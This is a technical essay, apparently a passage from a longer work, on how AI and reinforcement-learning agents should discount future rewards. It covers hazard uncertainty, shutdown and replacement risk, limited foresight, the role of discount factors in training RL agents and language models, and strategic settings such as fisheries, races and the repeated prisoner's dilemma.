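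Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a single γ. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) explains that this amounts to assuming the agent knows its hazard exactly. Other beliefs about the hazard lead to other discount functions. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) represents these beliefs with gamma distributions, which give weights of 1/(1 + t/β)^α. The ratio α/β is the average hazard, and a higher α means the agent is more certain of it. Sozou's case has α = 1. With α = 2 and the same average of 5%, the weight after a century is about 8%, between the two values in the table.

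Schultheis and colleagues also prove that, under hyperbolic weights of this kind, a steady stream of positive reward has an infinite expected total if α is 1 or less. In Sozou's case with k = 0.05, one unit a year is worth about 36 units over the first century, 79 over the first thousand years and 216 over the first million. The agent is certain to be lost eventually, but its expected lifetime is infinite. With α = 2, the total over all time is 40 units. So whether uncertainty about survival solves the go player's original problem depends on how much probability the player gives to hazards close to zero.

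### Weitzman's argument about interest rates

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, made a parallel argument about the return on capital. He argued that one should average the discount factors (the present values of £1 at each possible rate) rather than the rates themselves. Suppose that investments will earn either 1% or 10% a year for ever, with even odds. At 1%, £1 in a hundred years is worth 36.8p today, and at 10% it is worth less than a hundredth of a penny. The average is 18.4p, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 1.7% a year. Averaging the rates instead gives 5.5%, at which the £1 is worth only 0.4p. When the discount factors are averaged, the effective rate falls with delay towards the lowest possible rate. In this example it is 4.5% over ten years and 1.1% over five hundred.

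The economist Christian Gollier noticed that similar reasoning can give the opposite result if we calculate what £1 today would become in a century, rather than what £1 in a century is worth today. The £1 would grow to £2.72 at 1% or £22,026 at 10%, an average of £11,014, so a project would have to return about 9.3% a year to match that average. With this method, the effective rate rises towards the highest possible rate over longer periods.

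Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, resolved the puzzle by counting utility instead of pounds. If people choose their consumption sensibly and have logarithmic utility, they consume the same amount at first whichever rate turns out to be true. A century later they are about 8,100 times as rich in the 10% world as in the 1% world, so an extra pound does about 8,100 times less good in the 10% world. Gollier's average counts a pound as equally valuable in both. Once each pound is weighted by its marginal utility, both methods give the same falling rate, and with logarithmic utility it is exactly Weitzman's. Sozou's argument doesn't have this problem, because the probability that a reward survives is the average of e^(−λt), with no investment to value.

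Gollier's *Should We Discount the Far-Distant Future at Its Lowest Possible Rate?* (2009) shows that Weitzman's conclusion also requires shocks to the return to persist. If each year's return is independent of the last, the rate should be the same at every delay. In the example, drawing 1% or 10% afresh every year gives a constant effective rate of 5.4%, so £1 in a century is worth about 0.5p. Likewise, an agent that faces a new and unrelated danger each year should discount exponentially, but its rate should fall with delay if it is unsure about something permanent, such as whether its owners are reliable.

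### Does a falling rate make the agent change its plans?

In an earlier example, an agent with hyperbolic weights planned to wait for $110 on day 31 but then took $100 on day 30. If those weights come from an unknown hazard, an agent that learns from its own survival will keep to its plan. Suppose its weights are again 1/(1 + 0.2t) because it initially expects a hazard of 20% a day. Surviving 30 days would be very unlikely at that rate, so by day 30 its expected hazard has fallen to about 2.9%. Waiting one more day multiplies the weight by 7/7.2, which makes the $110 worth $106.94 on day 30. That is more than $100, so the agent still waits.

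In general, an agent that has survived until time d weights a reward at time t by S(t)/S(d), its chance of surviving until t given that it has survived until d. Dividing every weight by S(d) only rescales the weights, which meets the condition for consistency in Lattimore and Hutter's theorem. Halevy's *Diminishing Impatience* (2005) proves that an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability is consistent under any pattern of risk, provided that any pure time preference it has is exponential.

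Saito (2015), in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, argues that a falling hazard, which psychologists and biologists had used to explain human changes of mind, cannot explain them if people maximise expected utility and the chance of getting the reward falls steadily to zero with delay. The explanation can work if people give extra weight to certainty, as many do. For example, they might prefer a sure $100 to a 95% chance of $110, but a 19% chance of $110 to a 20% chance of $100, although the second pair of chances is the first divided by five. When the $100 is a month away, neither payment is certain, so they plan to wait for the $110. On the day itself the $100 is certain, and they take it.

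Dasgupta and Maskin disagree slightly with Halevy about what Sozou's agent would do. They say it should become more patient as the rewards approach, whereas on Halevy's analysis its ranking stays the same. I think each is right about a different kind of risk. If a single event, such as the agent's shutdown, would remove both payments, the agent's original plan already accounts for surviving until day 30, so its ranking doesn't change when it gets there. If each payment could disappear separately, at the same unknown hazard rate, seeing both last thirty days is twice as much evidence of safety, and on day 30 the $110 is worth $108.33 instead of $106.94. This extra evidence may lead the agent to prefer the later payment.

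A program can still get this wrong if it ignores how long it has already survived. If it applies 1/(1 + 0.2t) every day, with t counted from the present, it treats the hazard as 20% every morning and takes the $100. Schultheis and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the chance of having survived so far, so the best action depends on how long the agent has been running as well as on its surroundings.

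### When the agent does not know when the reward will come

Dasgupta and Maskin use uncertainty about timing to explain changes of mind. In their example, a blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but the bushes are too far apart to watch both. Blackberries are worth more but will probably ripen later, and either fruit may ripen early.

Suppose the raspberries are worth 100 and should be ripe on day 10, while the blackberries are worth 150 and should be ripe on day 20. The crows pose a hazard of 10% a day. Judged at the start, each fruit also has about a 4% chance of ripening on any given day before its expected date. At the start, the expected value of the raspberries is 47 and that of the blackberries is 56, so the bird watches the blackberries. If neither has ripened by day 6, the expected values are 70 for the raspberries and 69 for the blackberries, so the bird switches.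 The blackberries were attractive partly because they might ripen soon, and each day without ripe fruit reduces that chance. The raspberries also become less likely to ripen early, but this matters less because their expected date is close.

The bird switches as an inconsistent hyperbolic discounter would, but it has no reason to regret switching. On day 0 it would refuse to commit to the blackberries, because switching is part of its best plan. An observer who sees an agent change its mind therefore needs to know what the agent has learned since its first choice to tell whether it is inconsistent.

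The habit does harm when the situation changes. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that animals evolved urges that suit typical uncertainty about timing, and that these urges mislead them in laboratories, where food arrives on a fixed schedule. In experiments, pigeons chose between a small early reward and a larger later one, and could switch before the small one arrived. Pecking another key at the start made switching impossible. Few birds used this key at first, and most of those that came to use it regularly had often switched to the smaller reward in early rounds. A program trained where rewards often came early might acquire the same tendency and keep it in settings where rewards never come early.

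### Which risks belong in the rate?

Uncertainty justifies discounting only if it lowers the expected benefit. A project that will yield either nothing or 200 units of utility in ten years, with even odds, is worth 100 units in expectation. It would still be worth 100 if the possible outcomes ranged from −1,000 to 1,200 with the same average. Uncertainty about how many resources an agent will have later can even be a reason to value future resources more, and a prudent agent saves for this reason. If an agent with logarithmic utility expects to have 100 units of resources later, an extra unit would be worth 1/100. If the agent will instead have 50 or 150, with even odds, the extra unit is worth 1/50 or 1/150, which averages 1/75, a third more.

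*Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (Mintz-Woo 2019) proposes two conditions for including a risk in the discount rate. The event must lie outside the decision-maker's forecasting model, and what follows it must be equally good whatever the decision-maker chooses now. Human extinction from an asteroid is a typical example. Stern set δ at 0.1% a year to allow for the risk of extinction, so it is a hazard rate rather than pure time preference. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving for a century.

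The second condition has a useful consequence. Let S be the chance that the event has not happened by some date, and X the value of what follows if it has. Plans A and B are then worth

S × V(A) + (1 − S) × X and S × V(B) + (1 − S) × X

at that date, and the difference between them is S × (V(A) − V(B)). The agent can compare the plans without knowing X. Multiplying by S does not mean that the world after the event is worth nothing, only that the choice makes no difference to it.

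Mintz-Woo's first condition prevents double counting. Suppose a machine will produce 100 units of benefit in twenty years if it still works, and its hazard of breaking down is 5% a year. The expected benefit, which already accounts for breakdown, is about 37 units. Discounting it at 5% a year for the same risk would leave fewer than 14. The same mistake is easy to make in reinforcement learning. If a simulation has a 5% chance of ending at each step, and the designer also sets γ to 0.95 to account for that chance, the agent acts as if γ were 0.9025 and its expected lifetime were about 10 steps instead of 20.

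The second condition excludes risks that the agent can change. Suppose an agent receives one unit of utility a year and has a 5% chance of breaking down each year, so its expected total is 20. A repair would cut the risk to 1% and raise the total to 100. The agent should be willing to give up as much as 80% of its yearly utility, permanently, in exchange for the repair. If its designer included the 5% in a fixed discount rate and left breakdowns out of the model, the agent would see no benefit in the repair and would give up nothing for it.

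Some choices do not depend on the discount rate. The philosopher Toby Ord considers a technology that would either cause extinction immediately or multiply the quality of life at every later date by the same factor. If it might double the quality of life, a society should accept the gamble when its chance of survival is above 50%. The discount rate does not matter because the same sum of future utility, weighted by discounting and survival chances, appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. But Ord's result holds only if the choice leaves later risks unchanged. Suppose a technology carries a 20% risk of immediate extinction and would halve the later hazard from 2% to 1% a year, without making life any better. With δ = 0, expected future utility is 50 without the technology and 80 with it. With δ = 5%, the figures are 14.3 and 13.3, so the gamble is no longer worthwhile.

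### Shutdown, replacement and broken promises

The most obvious hazard for an AI agent is that someone will switch it off, and how much this matters depends on what the agent values. A reinforcement learner that counts only its own rewards loses all later reward at shutdown, so it should discount at the shutdown rate it expects. An agent that wants theorems proved, no matter who proves them, loses only the theorems that will go unproved without it. If a better program with the same aim takes over its computers, the shutdown is a gain. A shutdown on a date fixed in advance gives no reason to discount before that date.

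Agents also face a risk of replacement, which may rise as they age and newer programs appear. Halevy shows that an agent can still become more patient over time. Suppose a program's hazard of replacement grows by 3% a month from an unknown starting level, which the program expects to be 5% a month, with the same kind of uncertainty as in Sozou's model. If it survives for 50 months, its hazard is about 4.5 times what it was when new. But its survival suggests that it started with a low hazard, so its expected hazard has fallen to about 3.3%. If it had expected to start at only 2%, the effect of ageing would outweigh this evidence, and its expected hazard would rise towards 3%.

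A promise of later payment carries its own risk, since whoever made it may break it. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) treat this doubt as a discount on top of pure time preference, and find that the resulting rate falls as the wait gets longer. Halevy gives a simple example in which some promises are always kept and others never are. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer's promises are worthless. It will take $100 today over a promised $110 next month, which is worth only $99 to it. But it will prefer a promised $110 in thirteen months to a promised $100 in twelve, because both carry the same risk. If the developer offers the $100 on time a year later, the agent learns that the promises are good and waits for the $110 as planned. Halevy cites an experiment in which children chose delayed rewards more often after an adult had strengthened their trust. A developer could likewise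 make an agent more patient by keeping its promises, if the agent remembers them or can check the record.

Copies and successors can remove much of the hazard. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, analyse the same issue for human families. In their model, each year a person has a chance m of dying and humanity has a chance M of going extinct. A selfish person discounts by a factor of (1 − M)(1 − m). If someone cares about descendants as much as themselves and each death is matched by a birth, the factor is just 1 − M, because births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

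Copies of a program can carry on its goals, as descendants can for a person. Suppose that each year, every running copy has a 20% chance of being shut down, and there is a 3% chance that the developer withdraws the whole model. A copy that cares only about its own rewards has a yearly discount factor of 0.8 × 0.97, or about 0.78, and half of its total weight falls within three years. If it cares about a goal that all copies share, and someone always replaces the copies that stop, its factor is 0.97 and half of the weight falls within about 23 years. A flaw common to all copies, or a law against using them, belongs with the 3% risk because having more copies doesn't protect against it.

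Successors may only partly share the agent's goals. Growiec and Prettner consider a similar case from the point of view of a gene, which a child has about a one-half chance of inheriting. In the simplest version of their formula, with a constant population, the factor becomes (1 − M) × √(1 − m). In the example, this is about 0.87, and the effective horizon is about five years. A developer that changes its models' goals substantially between versions therefore gives each version a reason to prioritize early results.

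Growiec and Prettner argue that a greater danger of extinction makes people more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it, which is the paradox in their title. They make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk, but that describes most preventive measures. Greater danger can weaken or strengthen the case for such a measure, depending on how much of the danger it removes. Suppose humanity gains one unit of utility a year and faces, besides this extinction risk, other hazards of 1% a year that nobody can reduce. Cutting the extinction risk from 2% to 1% a year then adds 16.7 units to expected total utility, while cutting it from 5% to 4% adds only 3.3, as the paradox implies. But removing the risk completely adds 66.7 units if it was 2% and 83.3 if it was 5%.

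## Can limited foresight and learning justify a discount factor?

Uncertainty about survival can lower the expected value of a later reward. An agent may also neglect later rewards because it cannot work out what they will be. The online commenter Tim Tyler gave the example of a chess program with little computing power. It wrongly accepts its opponent's sacrifices and rarely makes good ones itself, as if it valued a quick gain over a later win.

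A typical chess program follows the possible moves to a certain depth, scores the positions it reaches with a quick formula, and picks the move that leads to the best score. Suppose the formula counts material, with a bishop worth 3 points and a queen worth 9. If giving up a bishop wins the queen three moves later, a program that searches two moves ahead scores the sacrifice as a loss of 3, while one that searches four scores it as a gain of 6. The two programs have the same goal and differ only in how far ahead they search.

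Perplexed replied that searching only a few moves ahead does not imply a preference for earlier wins. In chess, a win in fifty moves is as good as a win in five. The score assigned where the search stops is supposed to estimate how the rest of the game will go, so later moves still count. Someone who estimated a lifetime's pleasure by adding up the next few years would never put up with school. Tyler answered that good estimates also take computing power, and that a program with a million operations per second cannot look 150 moves ahead at go, however heavily it weights the result.

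Both were describing the same program, but Perplexed's distinction matters because extra computing time will change what the program does. It will search deeper and start to make the sacrifice, whereas an agent with a real preference for early rewards would see the later gain more clearly and still give it less weight.

### Noisy forecasts that look like impatience

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, work out how a perfectly patient agent behaves when its forecasts get less accurate the further ahead it looks. To estimate the utility u of a reward that arrives after a delay t, the agent mentally simulates the reward and gets a reading s, which equals u plus random noise. The noise has a mean of zero and a variance of v × t, which grows in proportion to the delay. The agent also knows from experience that the utility of such rewards has mean μ and variance w.

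If both the noise and the rewards follow a normal distribution, the best estimate weights each source of information by one over its variance. The weight on the simulation is then

D(t) = (1/vt) / (1/vt + 1/w) = w/(w + vt) = 1/(1 + at), where a = v/w

and the agent's estimate is μ + D(t) × (s − μ). The noise cancels out on average, so if μ is zero, the average estimate is D(t) × u. An observer who knew the true utilities and saw only the agent's choices would conclude that it was a hyperbolic discounter.

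Better foresight lowers the value of a. With a = 0.1 per year, a reward ten years away gets half its true weight. If the agent averages ten independent simulations, the noise variance falls to a tenth, a falls to 0.01, and the same reward gets 91% of its true weight. Experience with a kind of choice has a similar effect. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys appeared to discount by 10% per second when they chose between abstract rewards on a screen, but hardly discounted when the same choice resembled foraging.

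This does not mean the agent undervalues later rewards, given what it knows. Suppose μ is zero, D(t) is one half, and a simulation gives a reading of 10. High readings are partly due to luck, and when the reading is 10 the true value averages 5, so 5 is the right estimate. Multiplying it by a further discount factor would count the same uncertainty twice.

The estimate also shrinks towards the average for events of its kind, which need not be zero, so no single discount factor could reproduce all the resulting errors. If that average, μ, is 1 and a is 0.1, an event with a true utility of 0.5 will seem on average to be worth 0.75 when it is ten years away. An event with a true utility of −1 will seem neutral at ten years and attractive beyond that. In another of Gabaix and Laibson's examples, a driver approaching a pothole would lose 2 units of utility by swerving and 4 by hitting it, though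 hitting a typical pothole loses only 1. From a distance, the noise in the driver's estimate has nine times the variance of the true losses from potholes. The driver therefore estimates the loss at 1.3 on average and goes straight on.

An agent with limited foresight can switch from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as both approach, just as a hyperbolic discounter does. But unlike Strotz's Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast, it has no reason to bind itself to its earlier choice. It switches because it now sees the nearer reward more clearly, and binding itself would stop it from using that better information.

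The model gives little support to a constant discount rate. It produces exponential weights only if the variance of the noise grows exponentially. With a discount factor of 0.95 per year, the variance would have to rise from about 5% of w after one year to 168 times w after a century. Gabaix and Laibson call the necessary assumptions heroic.

### What the discount factor does during training

Reinforcement learning uses a constant discount factor partly because it makes learning easier. It keeps total reward finite and limits the effect of errors and noise.

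Many programs learn by estimating the value V of each state, meaning the discounted reward they can expect from there. In temporal-difference learning, the program takes a step, receives a reward r and reaches a new state with an estimated value V′. It then moves its estimate for the old state towards r + γV′, so each estimate inherits errors from the next. If every step adds an error of 1 in the same direction, the errors build up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99 and 10 when it is 0.9. Random variation also builds up. If the reward at each step varies independently with a variance of 1, the discounted total has a variance of 1/(1 − γ²), which is about 50 when γ is 0.99 and 5 when it is 0.9. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, note that training can become slow and unstable as γ approaches 1.

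In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, Petrik and Scherrer (2008) showed that an artificially low discount factor can produce much better results on some problems, including the video game Tetris, as well as speeding up the calculation. Researchers had previously assumed that the faster calculation gave worse results. Petrik and Scherrer first explained the improvement by the smaller build-up of errors, but found that the standard bounds on these errors were too loose to account for all of it. Their second explanation used tighter bounds that apply when rewards come only occasionally, as they do in Tetris.

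Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, traced a similar effect to the program's model of its surroundings. If the model is exact, as the rules of chess are, a shorter planning horizon can only make the policy worse. But if the program has to estimate the model from limited data, a shorter horizon can give a better policy, even when the designer judges that policy over the longer horizon.

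For example, suppose a delivery robot should discount rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. One route gives a reward of 5 immediately. Ten others each give a reward of 4 after ten steps, but the robot's estimates of those rewards have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 7.1, which is worth 6.4 after discounting. The robot will therefore usually choose that route, even though its actual reward is worth only 3.6 after discounting. If the robot plans with a factor of 0.95 instead, the same estimate is worth only 4.2 on average, so it will usually choose the immediate reward of 5.

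The lower factor helps only while the robot's estimates are poor. If one of the slow routes actually gave a reward of 7, it would be worth 6.3 at the proper factor, but a robot planning with 0.95 would value it at 4.2 and reject it, however good its data. A robot that shrank its estimates towards the average reward, as Gabaix and Laibson's agent does, could avoid the first mistake without a lower factor.

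Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a lower factor does in fact act like a form of shrinkage. Write γₑ for the proper factor and γ for the lower one. With the lower factor, temporal-difference learning changes an estimate in proportion to r + γV′ − V. Multiplying this by γₑ/γ, and reducing the size of each learning step to compensate, gives

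(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV′ − V − 2λV, where λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ)

This is the update for the proper factor with larger rewards and one extra term, −2λV. A penalty of λV² on large value estimates would produce the same term. Statisticians call such a penalty a regulariser. It makes a few lucky samples less likely to produce extreme estimates. Lowering the factor from 0.99 to 0.9 corresponds to a λ of 0.05.

In experiments on small random grids, Amit and colleagues found that a lower discount factor helped most when the program had little data, when the data covered the grid evenly, and when the program moved slowly from one part of the grid to another. An ordinary penalty on the size of the program's parameters worked about as well on these grids, so a designer can often get the benefit without changing the discount factor.

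The planning horizon can also vary from state to state. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao and colleagues (2019) had a program learn how quickly its model's errors accumulated around each state, and plan further ahead where the model was accurate. This is close to Tyler's advice not to write a fixed discount rate into a machine's goals.

A low discount factor can also stop an agent from ever reaching its goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) calls discounting "a kind of mathematical hack" and gives the example of an agent five steps from its goal. The steps cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the agent can instead stay where it is forever at a cost of 1 each time. Without discounting, going to the goal costs 15 and staying has an infinite total cost. With a factor of 0.9, going costs about 11.4 and staying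 costs only 10, so the agent never leaves. With a factor of 0.95, going costs about 13.1 and staying costs 20, so the agent goes to the goal.

### A learner without a best policy

In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) object to discounting in tasks that never end, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre. In a small world, a program can store a separate choice for every state, and some policy is then best from every state. A program in a large world has to use function approximation, which replaces the full table of choices with a neural network or similar formula that has a limited number of adjustable parameters. Such a program cannot carry out every policy, and it usually cannot carry out the best one.

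The remaining policies may not include one that is best from every state. Suppose a cleaning robot's network cannot tell the kitchen from the hall. One policy has a discounted value of 10 starting from the kitchen and 5 starting from the hall, while another has 6 and 8. Neither is better from both rooms, so the instruction to maximize discounted value does not determine which policy to choose.

The designer could rank the policies by weighting the rooms. Naik and colleagues reject putting all the weight on the room where the robot starts, because a robot that runs for years may never return there. A more natural choice is to weight each room by how often the robot is in it under the policy in question. But then the discount factor has no effect on the ranking. If the robot's starting state follows its long-run pattern, so does every later state, and the expected reward at each step is the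 long-run average, r̄. The discounted total is

r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ)

so the policy with the highest average reward comes first whatever γ is. Naik and colleagues recommend using average reward as the objective from the start.

Naik and colleagues' argument is strongest against designers who discount only for convenience. For an agent with a real pure time preference, the obvious objective is the discounted total from the present onward. Naik and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to the early part of the agent's life, but having a pure time preference means giving more weight to what comes earlier.

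γ can still lead to worse policies in practice, because common algorithms pick the action with the highest discounted value in the current state rather than maximising the weighted average above. In an example from Naik and colleagues, going left gives a reward of 1 immediately and going right gives a reward of 2 after five steps. With γ = 0.8, the later reward is worth about 0.66, so the agent goes left. With γ = 0.9, it is worth 1.18, so the agent goes right. If both routes lead back to the choice equally quickly, going right gives twice as much reward in the long run. A high enough γ would always give the policy with the best average reward, but the value needed depends on the environment, which the designer may not know. Learning also becomes less stable as γ rises.

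### Discounting as part of what the designer wants

Some recent work instead treats the discount function as part of the goal and lets it take other shapes. Moghimi and colleagues' method works with any discount function that never rises with delay, and with different attitudes to risk. In one test, an agent crosses a grid to one of six targets, some of which are gambles. An agent that cares only about the average payoff picks the second-nearest target under exponential discounting with a factor of 0.8, and the nearest under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. With the same change, a strongly risk-averse agent switches from the fourth target to the sixth. Hyperbolic weights fall faster than exponential ones at first and more slowly later, so they can favour either a quick gamble or a safe reward far away.

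An agent with such weights has to keep track of elapsed time, which *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* left out of the policy. Moghimi and colleagues included it, and their agent kept to its original plan and scored better on a set of Atari video games. For tasks without an end, they use the chosen discount function up to some horizon and then switch to an exponential one, with a proven limit on the resulting loss.

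### Which factor do developers use for language models?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning treats each token as an action and usually gives a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, reports that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor γ to 1. The total reward is finite without discounting because every answer ends.

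A discount factor below 1 would penalise long answers. With a factor of 0.9999 per token, a correct answer of 500 tokens keeps about 95% of its reward, and one of 5,000 tokens keeps about 61%. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) gives this penalty as the reason for using a factor of 1. *TPPO* (2026), a method for training models to reason, also uses 1 in its main experiments.

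Some researchers see discounting as a way to get shorter answers. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) points out that reasoning models can write at great length even when asked for 2 + 3. It suggests training one model with several discount rates, each tied to an instruction such as "Work as quickly as possible".

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* tested a simple version, which multiplies the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each token of reasoning. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B's average response fell from 218 tokens to 170, and its accuracy stayed at 91.1%. Llama 3 8B's average response shrank by 13%, with about the same accuracy. The discount applied only to the reasoning, not to the final answer. When it applied to the whole response, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, partly because the model sometimes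 dropped zeros from long numbers.

A discount factor that is too low makes a model give up accuracy for brevity. Suppose one way of solving a problem takes 1,000 tokens and succeeds 90% of the time, while another takes 200 tokens and succeeds 80% of the time. The longer method has the higher expected reward with a factor of 0.9999 per token (0.81 against 0.78), but the shorter one does with a factor of 0.9995 (0.72 against 0.55).

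The discount factor used in training can affect how a model reasons. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used different discount factors for different rewards. A low factor worked well for a penalty on repetition, because it concentrated the penalty on the tokens close to the repeated words. But a low factor on the reward for correct answers made the model switch between approaches and quickly abandon any that did not seem to lead directly to an answer.

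Discounting can do more harm when a model has to carry out a long task. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to use simulated phone apps, for example to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the others. A step here was a whole turn, in which the model called a tool and read the result. The table shows how many test tasks the models completed, averaged over three training runs.

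| Model size in parameters | Completed with γ = 0.95 | Completed with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% |

With a factor of 0.95, the first turn of a successful ten-turn attempt gets 63% of the final reward, but the first turn of a successful twenty-turn attempt gets only 38%. The shortest success therefore tends to get the most credit, and the model learns to take fewer turns. The two smaller models' attempts were 9% and 20% shorter than with a standard method without discounting. Ma and colleagues found that most of the lost successes were on medium and hard tasks, which needed the missing steps. The discounted 35-billion-parameter model's results varied a good deal between runs, but a second training method also did much worse with discounting at that size.

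### Does the trained agent inherit the factor?

The discount factor affects the decisions of any program that chooses by comparing discounted values. If the designer picked 0.8 to make training stable, the program will go left in the example above, even if the designer cares equally about rewards at all times. The designer can reduce this problem by raising the factor as the program's estimates improve.

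γ affected which outputs training made more likely in the language models described above, but the models do not calculate a discounted total when they answer. A model trained with a factor of 0.95 per turn may tend to finish early because it values early results more. Or it may have learned a general habit of brevity, or a mistaken belief that extra turns rarely help. All three could lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. For instance, a model with only a habit of brevity might give a short answer that recommends a thirty-year investment.

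Training with γ = 1 doesn't show that a model is patient, either. It gives every token in an answer an equal share of the credit, but the episode ends with the answer or the task, and nothing that happens later affects the reward. A model that cares about the next century and one that cares about nothing after the episode would earn the same reward if they acted alike during it. The factor also applies to tokens or turns, not to months, so researchers have to test the trained model to find out whether it will choose $100 now or $110 next month.

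## How do rivals change the rate at which an agent should discount?

A rival can respond to an agent's plans or try to act first, whereas a machine's risk of breaking down does not depend on how long its owner plans to wait. An agent with no pure time preference may therefore use a resource quickly when others want it and slowly when it has the resource to itself. Its best plan changes, but it cares about later utility as much as before. In bargaining and under threats, however, an agent can gain from actually having a different discount rate if the other side knows about it.

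### Stocks that others can take

Suppose an agent with δ = 0 owns timber worth 100 units, which grows by 5% a year, and a rival has an 8% chance each year of taking all of it. If the agent waits a year, it can expect 105 × 0.92 = 96.6 units, so it should cut the timber now. The risk of theft raises the discount rate on this timber, as any other hazard would, but not the rate on utility. The agent should therefore let a second forest grow if nobody else can enter it.

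Hiring a guard can make waiting worthwhile for the agent. If it spends 2 units a year on a guard who cuts the risk to 1%, waiting yields 98 × 1.05 × 0.99, or about 101.9 units.

When several agents share a stock, the risk each one faces comes from the others' plans. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two countries that fish in the same sea. *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) sets out the model's solution. The stock is scaled so that an unfished sea settles at 1. A stock of s left after one season's fishing becomes s^α by the next, where α is between 0 and 1. Each country's utility is the logarithm of its own catch, and both discount by the same factor γ per season.

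A single owner would leave a share αγ of the stock each season. Two countries, each responding as well as it can to the other, would leave only αγ/(2 − αγ). The table shows the long-run result when α = 0.5 and everyone is very patient (γ = 0.99).

| | One owner | Two countries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the stock left each season | 49.5% | 32.9% |
| Stock at the start of a season | 0.495 | 0.329 |
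| Total catch per season | 0.250 | 0.221 |

The two countries take a larger share of the fish but catch 12% less in total, because the stock is smaller.

Each country takes about 34% of whatever stock it finds. If one country leaves an extra fish, it can expect its rival to take 34% of whatever that fish adds to the next season's stock. This has the same effect as a hazard of 34% per season and lowers the country's effective discount factor from 0.99 to about 0.66. A single owner with a discount factor of 0.66 would leave exactly as much. Someone who saw only the catches might conclude that the countries care very little about the future.

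The countries overfish because each adjusts its catch to the current stock. Amir and Nannerup prove that if both commit to fixed catch schedules, they leave as many fish as a single owner would. An extra fish left in the water then does not increase the rival's catch, so the country that left it gets the whole benefit.

This difference can determine whether the resource survives. Suppose the stock left in the sea always grows by 8% a season, and γ is 0.95. Countries with fixed schedules leave 95% of the fish, so the stock grows by 2.6% a season. Countries that adjust their catches leave about 90.5%, and the stock shrinks by about 2.3% a season until almost nothing is left. Amir and Nannerup suggest that a regulator could ask users to submit schedules and fine anyone who departs from them. If the others keep to their schedules, no user can gain by departing from its own. But the proof assumes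 that the stock grows predictably and that one user's catch does not affect the price another gets.

Threats can also restrain the countries. In *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987), each country keeps to an agreed catch as long as the other does, and if either breaks the agreement, both return to heavy fishing for good. With α = 0.5, this threat can hold the countries to the single owner's catch if γ is at least about 0.55. Real users of shared resources often show similar restraint. *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* (2025) cites field studies by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, which suggested that local governance and mutual restraint can prevent overuse. How steeply an agent should discount a shared stock therefore depends on what agreements it can make and enforce.

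### Races

A rival can also make an agent act sooner when only one of them can have the prize. Suppose an agent can open a mine at a cost of 100. The mine is worth 80 now, and its value rises by 10 a year until it reaches 200 in twelve years. An agent with δ = 0 and no rivals should wait twelve years and make a profit of 100.

Now suppose a rival could open the same mine, and whoever opens it first keeps it. If the rival plans to open it in twelve years, the agent does better to open it a day earlier. The rival then does better to open it a day before that, and the date keeps moving earlier until about two years from now, when the mine is worth little more than the cost of opening it. Both would prefer to wait and split the 100, but neither can trust the other to do so.

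The race is so severe because the loser gets nothing. If the loser could open a similar mine nearby, moving first would be worth less and both rivals could wait longer.

### When rivals meet again

If rivals expect to deal with each other repeatedly, a patient agent may have reason to give up an immediate gain. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), each player gets R = 3 if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets T = 5, and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does.

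Suppose the players meet for an unlimited number of rounds, and each cooperates until the other defects, after which it defects forever. A player who always cooperates gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − γ). A player who defects gets T now and P in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1 − γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 − γ)

Multiplying by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

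With these payoffs, γ must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. A milder punishment requires a higher γ. If the players return to cooperation after two rounds of mutual defection, γ must be at least about 0.62.

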